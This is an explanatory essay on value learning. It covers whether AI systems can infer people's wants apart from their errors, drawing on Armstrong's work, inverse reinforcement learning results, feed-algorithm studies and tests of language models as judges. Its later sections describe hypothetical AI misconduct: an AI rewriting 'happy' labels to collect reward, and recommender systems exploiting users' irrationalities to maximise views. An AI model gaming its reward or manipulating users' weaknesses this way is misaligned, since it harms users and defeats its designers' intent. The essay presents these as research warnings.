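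The result is more awkward for a designer who hopes to treat every choice as something the user wants. Under the greedy decomposition, the user wants to linger on an angry tweet when it appears and wants to answer "no" when someone asks whether she would like more tweets like it. This fits everything she does, but the company can't use it to decide which feed to build.

The company also has to decide what a user has chosen. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared the values users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. These matched fairly well for posts from accounts the user followed (a correlation of 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended to express values opposed to the user's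 own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

Replies may be part of the reason. Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values better than their replies did, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A man who writes "this is nonsense" under a post has chosen to reply, but we need a labelling rule to conclude that he wants more posts like it. The evidence about replies is limited, since the researchers recorded only 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and few were replies.

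### Training on what people approve of

Companies often train chatbots on people's approval. A language model writes two answers, a person picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict these choices. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Nobody has to decide what the person wants or whether she has made a mistake, so this method could still work if the objection is correct.

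Choosing content by approval also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues used their survey to build a third feed for each user, made up of the ten tweets the user most wanted out of the 20 or so collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own political side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool of tweets was small and the algorithm had picked half of it, so a larger pool might give better results. Even so, people may approve of a feed that mostly agrees with them.

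Forcing people to pick an answer can also mislead the machine. Suppose a woman has to choose between a frank letter of condolence and a gentle one, and can't rank them. She may pick the frank one on Monday and the gentle one on Tuesday. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that someone who can't compare two options but has to choose between them will look less than fully rational to the machine.

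They recommend letting people decline to choose, and designing the AI to keep track of how unsure it is about their preferences. In their model, an AI that assists a person of limited rationality will stay under that person's control only if it represents this uncertainty. The AI must also assume some connection between what the person says and what she wants. If it began by treating every decomposition and its sign-reversed twin as equally likely, hearing her say "stop" would leave it exactly as unsure as before whether she wanted it to stop.

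Training for good answers also tends to make a model worse at imitating people. The 2026 paper by Binz and colleagues compares language models before and after companies turned them into assistants, using responses from 208,021 people. The assistants were consistently worse at predicting what people did. The gap was small, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations across four generations of Qwen models trained to follow instructions. The gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks, possibly because training for correct answers removes human biases that the original models had picked up. If so, the companies are already correcting human errors by a standard of their own. That is easier to defend for a logic puzzle, which has a right answer, than for the dieter's choice about cake, where there is no established answer to check against.

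### Agreeing on norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with broad responsibilities. People's preferences change, conflict from one setting to another, and often form only when someone has to choose. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A person helping to train the AI would then judge whether an answer met the agreed standards, which may differ from saying which answer she liked.

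This approach is least affected if the objection is right, because people can state many norms in terms of what someone says and does. The assistant that caters for office parties could follow three rules: order what the organiser asked for, include something for anyone who has requested no sugar, and never press food on a person who has declined it. It can follow these rules without deciding whether eating the cake would be a mistake.

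The main difficulty is reaching agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute such standards. They suggest looking for terms that people with different values could all accept, rather than adding up everyone's preferences, but they present this as a research programme, not a finished method. Rules that people agreed on for familiar cases may also give bad results in new ones.

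Ordinary standards for helping people often refer to their wants and weaknesses. For example, we expect a good assistant to support what someone is trying to do and not to exploit her lapses. If judgements of rationality add nothing to prediction, designers have to replace such standards with rules about conduct, such as "don't offer cake to anyone who has asked you not to". This rule doesn't protect a dieter who never mentioned her diet, and if someone who asked not to be offered cake later asks for a slice, the designers need another rule about which request to follow.

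## Value learning if the judgements carry norms of their own

If the objection fails, someone who says that the dieter slipped is telling an assistant that she should have gone without the cake. The assistant could not learn this by predicting her behaviour, so it would need the rule people use to label behaviour as well as a record of what they do. Nobody can write that rule out in full, so designers would have to teach it mostly by example.

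### A few examples and a library

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In both, people start by labelling a few cases for an AI. They might tell it that the effect of a random number on the price of chocolates is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook options they have never come across. The AI generalises from these labels to its own categories of preference, belief and bias.

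In the optimistic scenario, the AI's categories are close enough to human ones for it to learn the rest by reading psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. Without the labels, it would have no reason to take this material at face value, because writing is behaviour too. Armstrong suggests that, to such an AI, the material would be like a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should treat as a source of facts. But an AI that already has a rough idea of what a preference is can read a paper about anchoring as information about anchoring, so a short list of labels could let it learn a very long rule.

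In the pessimistic scenario, wants and errors are too closely mixed for a few examples to separate them. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and much less similar to hindsight bias or racial bias. An AI that grouped these by similarity might therefore class anchoring as a taste. When it read a psychology paper, it would learn only that a psychologist had written those words, which it could have predicted anyway.

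Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would want to know whether Herodotus said it, what he had lived through and how war has changed since. Those questions draw on an understanding of what people want and how they exaggerate, which the AI was supposed to get from its reading. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't help a system classify photographs that people had labelled wrongly. Designers could correct the AI's mistakes one by one, but it might still go wrong wherever they hadn't supplied labels.

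### Whether "want" is a concept like any other

Armstrong objects that it is circular to use theory of mind, the psychologists' term for whatever people use to interpret one another, as a shortcut. If designers could find it in the brain and copy it, the AI could apply it to anybody. But he argues that picking it out from everything else in the brain requires the same kind of judgement as separating wants from errors.

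Suppose Ruth watches the customer refuse to pay the rude seller £8, and a brain scan shows her comparing the chocolates, feeling annoyed with the seller, and remembering an argument with her sister. Someone has to decide which of these belong to her rule for judging mistakes and which interfere with it. Armstrong accepts that labels on parts of the brain, such as "this is a pleasure centre", would probably reduce the number of examples needed.

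Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. He imagines a new factory worker who shadows a colleague called Alice. Now and then Alice says that a machine is "flooping" and hits it. The worker notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt, and gradually learns what the word means, although even Alice is sometimes unsure. Byrnes thinks aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, then "wants to be accepted", and eventually "want" in general. An engineer could train a model to predict people without any labels, then use examples of human motivation to pick out a fuzzy concept within it.

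Byrnes thought this was compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which he took to be about modelling people as mostly rational agents with a reward function. Armstrong answered that the theorem covers any agent pursuing a reward function, however irrational. Byrnes corrected his wording but kept his main point. He seems right, because the theorem rules out learning people's wants from unlabelled behaviour, and his method uses labels.

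The two disagree less than it first appears, because each label in Byrnes's method is a small normative assumption. They differ over how many labels the AI would need and how far the concept would extend to new cases. It matters little if Alice hits a machine that was only half flooping, but doubtful cases of wanting matter more because a powerful assistant may have to act on them.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested a way to manage with fewer labels. People's actions and approval are often biased differently. For example, people usually act more impatiently than they would endorse. If the same wants underlie both, an AI can compare the two and attribute the differences to bias, though Martin still expected to need some labels. The assumption of shared wants is doubtful for someone who approves of opera because her friends do.

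### The programmers' verdicts in a clickbait detector

Labels can enter a system without anybody thinking of them as judgements about rationality. Armstrong's example is a social media company that wants less clickbait in its feeds. Its programmers collect examples and train a neural network to find posts that attract similar engagement. They sort the results into clear clickbait and clear non-clickbait, retrain the network, and repeat this until it works well. They may also inspect which features the network relies on and remove any that seem accidental.

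Building a clickbait detector is like building a detector for photographs of dogs, except that whether a post is clickbait depends on what readers want. Clickbait is roughly a post that people are likely to click on but don't really want to see. Suppose one reader in ten clicks on "You won't believe what this actor looks like now" and one in ten clicks on a flood warning. Click rates don't distinguish the two, so the programmers have to use their own view of what readers want to decide that only the post about the actor is clickbait.

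They use it again when they choose which doubtful posts to label, decide that the network has trained long enough, and audit its output. In Armstrong's view, a programmer who sees the flood warning in the clickbait pile and adjusts a setting is putting her own assumptions about people into the system, though she may call this debugging.

He doesn't object to this, since programmers and users mostly share those assumptions and there may be no other practical method. But he wants programmers to notice what they are doing, because their judgements may differ from the users' and a detector built from those judgements may fail on kinds of post that nobody had in mind. For example, a programmer who finds celebrity gossip worthless may label all of it clickbait, including gossip that readers are glad to have read.

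### Learning wants and errors together

Some engineers would prefer to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A system that allows only for random noise can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later. A system that assumes the student is impatient might infer that the student loves writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

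Because of the theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions, including that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One of their methods learned a model of the person's planning from tasks whose true rewards were known, then used that model to infer the rewards in other tasks. Another method also assumed that people are close to rational. It first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the person's behaviour.

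The tests used simulated walkers, because nobody knows the true reward function of a real person. Each walker moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Of the 12 kinds of walker, one was optimal, five had biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by the true reward a good planner would collect by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum. They also checked how often each method predicted a walker's moves after the walls had changed. The table includes separate results for a naive impatient walker, which fails to foresee temptation.

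| Method | Reward recovered, average of all walkers | Reward recovered, naive walker | Moves predicted, naive walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| Assume random noise | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Learn both together, starting from a near-rational planner | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Learn both together without that start | 3% | 3% | 71% |

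A method can predict behaviour well without recovering what someone wants. The method in the last row predicted the naive walker's moves best but recovered almost none of what the walker wanted. Starting from a near-rational planner made the predictions about nine percentage points less accurate but recovered about 85 points more of the reward.

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But for the optimal walker, an exact calculation of good planning recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximating planning with a network lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained, and they recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about bias. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, which should reduce the approximation error, but a better network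 would still need an assumption to rule out reversed signs.

### How wrong the planner can be

An assumed planner will never be exactly right, so designers need to know how much its errors matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that some errors are harmless. For example, an observer who misjudges how noisily a person chooses can still rank every policy correctly, because the mistake only scales the inferred rewards up or down.

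Errors about how people discount the future are much more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard planners, the inferred reward function may be nearly unrelated to the true one if the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate or the effects of their actions.

Suppose an observer thinks a woman values rewards tomorrow at 95% of rewards today. He considers adding to her reward function a gain of 95 for an evening of drinking and a loss of 100 the next day. At his assumed rate, the addition is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. It changes none of the choices he expects from her, so her behaviour gives him no reason to include it or leave it out. But if she really values rewards tomorrow at 90% of rewards today, the addition makes the evening worth 95 − 0.9 × 100 = 5. He could equally have added a gain of 9,500 and a loss of 10,000, which would make the evening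 worth 500. An assistant that used his reward function with her true discount rate might then send her out drinking every night.

These are worst cases. The theorems show that nothing in the method rules out such a reward function, but a given program may well choose a sensible one. Designers could also exclude strange reward functions in advance, provided they didn't exclude the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about the planner caused large errors, but more accurate assumptions reduced them. So better psychology helps, but it doesn't guarantee success.

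Recent work relaxes some older assumptions. Most methods treat a person's policy as fixed, whereas *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning how to get what they want. A beginner at chess who keeps losing her queen does not want to lose it, and her later games help to show this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and keeps only the reward functions compatible with all of them. This can rule out many reward functions if the demonstrators want the same thing and are not too bad at getting it. If they could be arbitrarily bad, the theorem implies that every reward function would remain.

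### Language models as judges

Language models may remove the need to specify a planner by hand, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing about what people want and how they go wrong. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model supplies the possible preferences and the likelihood of each action for inverse planning. These estimates replace a hand-specified planner, so the result depends on how accurately they reflect the way people pursue their goals.

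Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2024 overestimated how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, they asked models to predict choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

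Yet GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do. Its ranking of the choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment correlated with people's at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for electric shocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that people also expect others to be more rational than they are, and that engineers should distinguish matching people's expectations from matching their behaviour. They did not ask people to predict the same gambles, so the comparison is incomplete. An assistant that overrates people's rationality risks mistaking their errors for preferences, and would conclude, for example, that Martin likes crisps more than he does.

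In other experiments, researchers ask models directly for verdicts. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with help from language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to state whether Mary knew about the mould, predict whether she would pay or report it, and, once told that she had paid, judge whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, including GPT-5, which the researchers added later. Guessing would score 50%.

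| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 50 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 64 | 40 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 84 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 74 | 66 |

Scores far below 50% suggest a consistent error, probably that the models judged Mary by what the story said about the mould rather than by what she knew. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the person knew in the prompt, its score on verdicts rose from 25% to 84%, while GPT-4o's rose only to 42%. Of the models in the table, o1-preview was the best at predicting behaviour but not at judging it, so the two skills are at least partly separate. Newer, stronger models may do better. The stories are also easy to judge, because hardly anyone would blame Mary, so a perfect score would not show that a model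 could handle cases where people disagree.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a sharper separation. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models' estimates of who was the doctor came close to what Bayes' rule requires. But when asked about a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way, the models condemned that person more strongly than people in an earlier study had.

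Calling something "hypocrisy" is itself a judgement. Someone could think it accurate to say that a surgeon is more likely to be a man, but wrong to say so in some settings. Whether these views are inconsistent depends on which norms apply to speaking, and the models' estimates do not determine those norms.

Models can also apply a different standard from people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares models' and people's answers about allocating healthcare on the basis of patients' behaviour. The models assigned less fault than people did and rated such allocation as more unfair, both by more than a standard deviation. The models' answers also depended heavily on what information a patient had been able to get, which made little difference to people's answers. A designer who used these models to label behaviour would therefore teach an AI the models' standard instead of the public's,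 though some readers may prefer it.

### Why predicted verdicts are not instructions

According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a language model's judgement only predicts words, whereas a person's expresses what the person cares about. This is close to the redundancy claim, but restricted to machines. Even if it is correct, a model that predicted human verdicts perfectly would be very useful. Such a model might also seem to make the dispute pointless, since a single system would predict both what people do and whether others will call it a mistake.

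Suppose such a system is shopping for the customer who dislikes the rude seller. It correctly predicts that Ruth will call refusing the £8 box a mistake and that Colin will not. It also predicts that the customer will side with Colin in the shop and with Ruth on the bus home. The system still has to decide whether to buy the box, and its predictions don't determine which of the four verdicts it should follow.

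The system's designers could tell it to follow whatever the customer will think on the bus, but that instruction would be a normative assumption. They could instead ask the system to predict which verdict people would want it to follow. Ruth and Colin may disagree about that too, and the designers would again have to choose between them.

The choice of whose verdicts to follow matters only when they conflict. If everyone the assistant might listen to thinks that a man shouldn't have emailed his boss at midnight, it can offer to hold his next midnight email until morning without making that choice. An assistant that predicts verdicts well can therefore do a lot of uncontroversial good and recognise many of the cases where it should ask.

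### Judges who differ and cases nobody foresaw

Asking only helps if the designers know whom to ask. The person affected seems the natural choice, but she may be drunk, misinformed or a young child. Following the majority of judges would give a definite answer, but it could make a minority's ordinary wants look like errors. If most people labelling examples think nobody could really want to fast for a month, an assistant might keep offering food to someone fasting for religious reasons. Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explain bad behaviour differently suggests that such disagreements could be systematic. Designers can keep different groups' labels separate instead of averaging them, but the assistant must then pick one set for each user.

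Even judges who agree now may have no settled opinion about situations they have never met. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses how to extend a concept when the circumstances that gave it meaning change. He imagines an AI that learns about happiness from pictures in which every smiling person has the word "happy" written underneath. At first it doesn't matter whether the AI is tracking the smile or the word. But once it can change the writing, it could get its reward by writing "happy" under pictures of miserable people. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the smile and the word no longer always go together, and to produce several possible interpretations of what its designers meant.

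The same could happen with "mistake". People who say that the dieter slipped usually assume that her temptation is hard to remove and that she will regret giving in. If one drug could remove the craving and another the regret, either assumption could be false while the other stayed true, and people who had always agreed about her might disagree about which drug would help her.

An old concept can have one obvious successor or several. Armstrong's example is temperature, which now has both a definition in physics and a meaning to do with how warm people feel. He knows of no theory showing whether human values can be extended safely to very strange situations. He finds some encouragement in history, where people extended the claim that all men are created equal until it supported votes for women. That took well over a century and a great deal of argument, and a fast-moving AI system might not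 leave time for such a process.

### Using people's errors against them

An AI that has learned to recognise errors can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 new videos to a user each day. Each video has features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and features that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between a video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on this user. The probability that the user watches to the end is

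e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

The user's reward is 10 − 100Δ_R² for watching and zero for doing something else. Tricks therefore affect what the user watches but add nothing to the reward.

Suppose a documentary has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.75. The user will finish it with probability 0.45 and gain 5. A quiz full of cliffhangers has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.10, so the user will finish it with probability 0.78 and lose 5. A system whose objective is to get videos watched will recommend the quiz.

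In the simulation, a system given information about both the preferences and the irrationalities of its users got them to watch about 77% of its videos and left them with a reward of about −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would like best got only 46% of its videos watched, but gave users a reward of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that were designed to get views but started with information about only preferences or only irrationalities. The one given preferences did users less harm than the one given irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and deduce their values from behaviour.

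That conclusion is hard to follow in practice. Someone who knows what Martin wants and watches what he does can soon work out where he goes wrong. In the simulation, too, the systems with the goal of getting views gradually learned what they had not known at the start and came to behave like the one with full knowledge. Keeping knowledge of errors from a system with a bad goal therefore delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. The model is also very simple, and its result depends partly on the assumption that tricks give users no pleasure, although some cliffhangers do.

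Even so, the warning applies to designers with good intentions. Gorman and Armstrong expect them to find suitable normative assumptions by trial and error, so for a time a system may have detailed information about people's weaknesses while its goals are still wrong. An assistant that has learned that the dieter cannot resist cake in front of her can move the plate away. If it works for a caterer who charges by the slice, it could use the same information to sell her more cake by keeping the plate in front of her.
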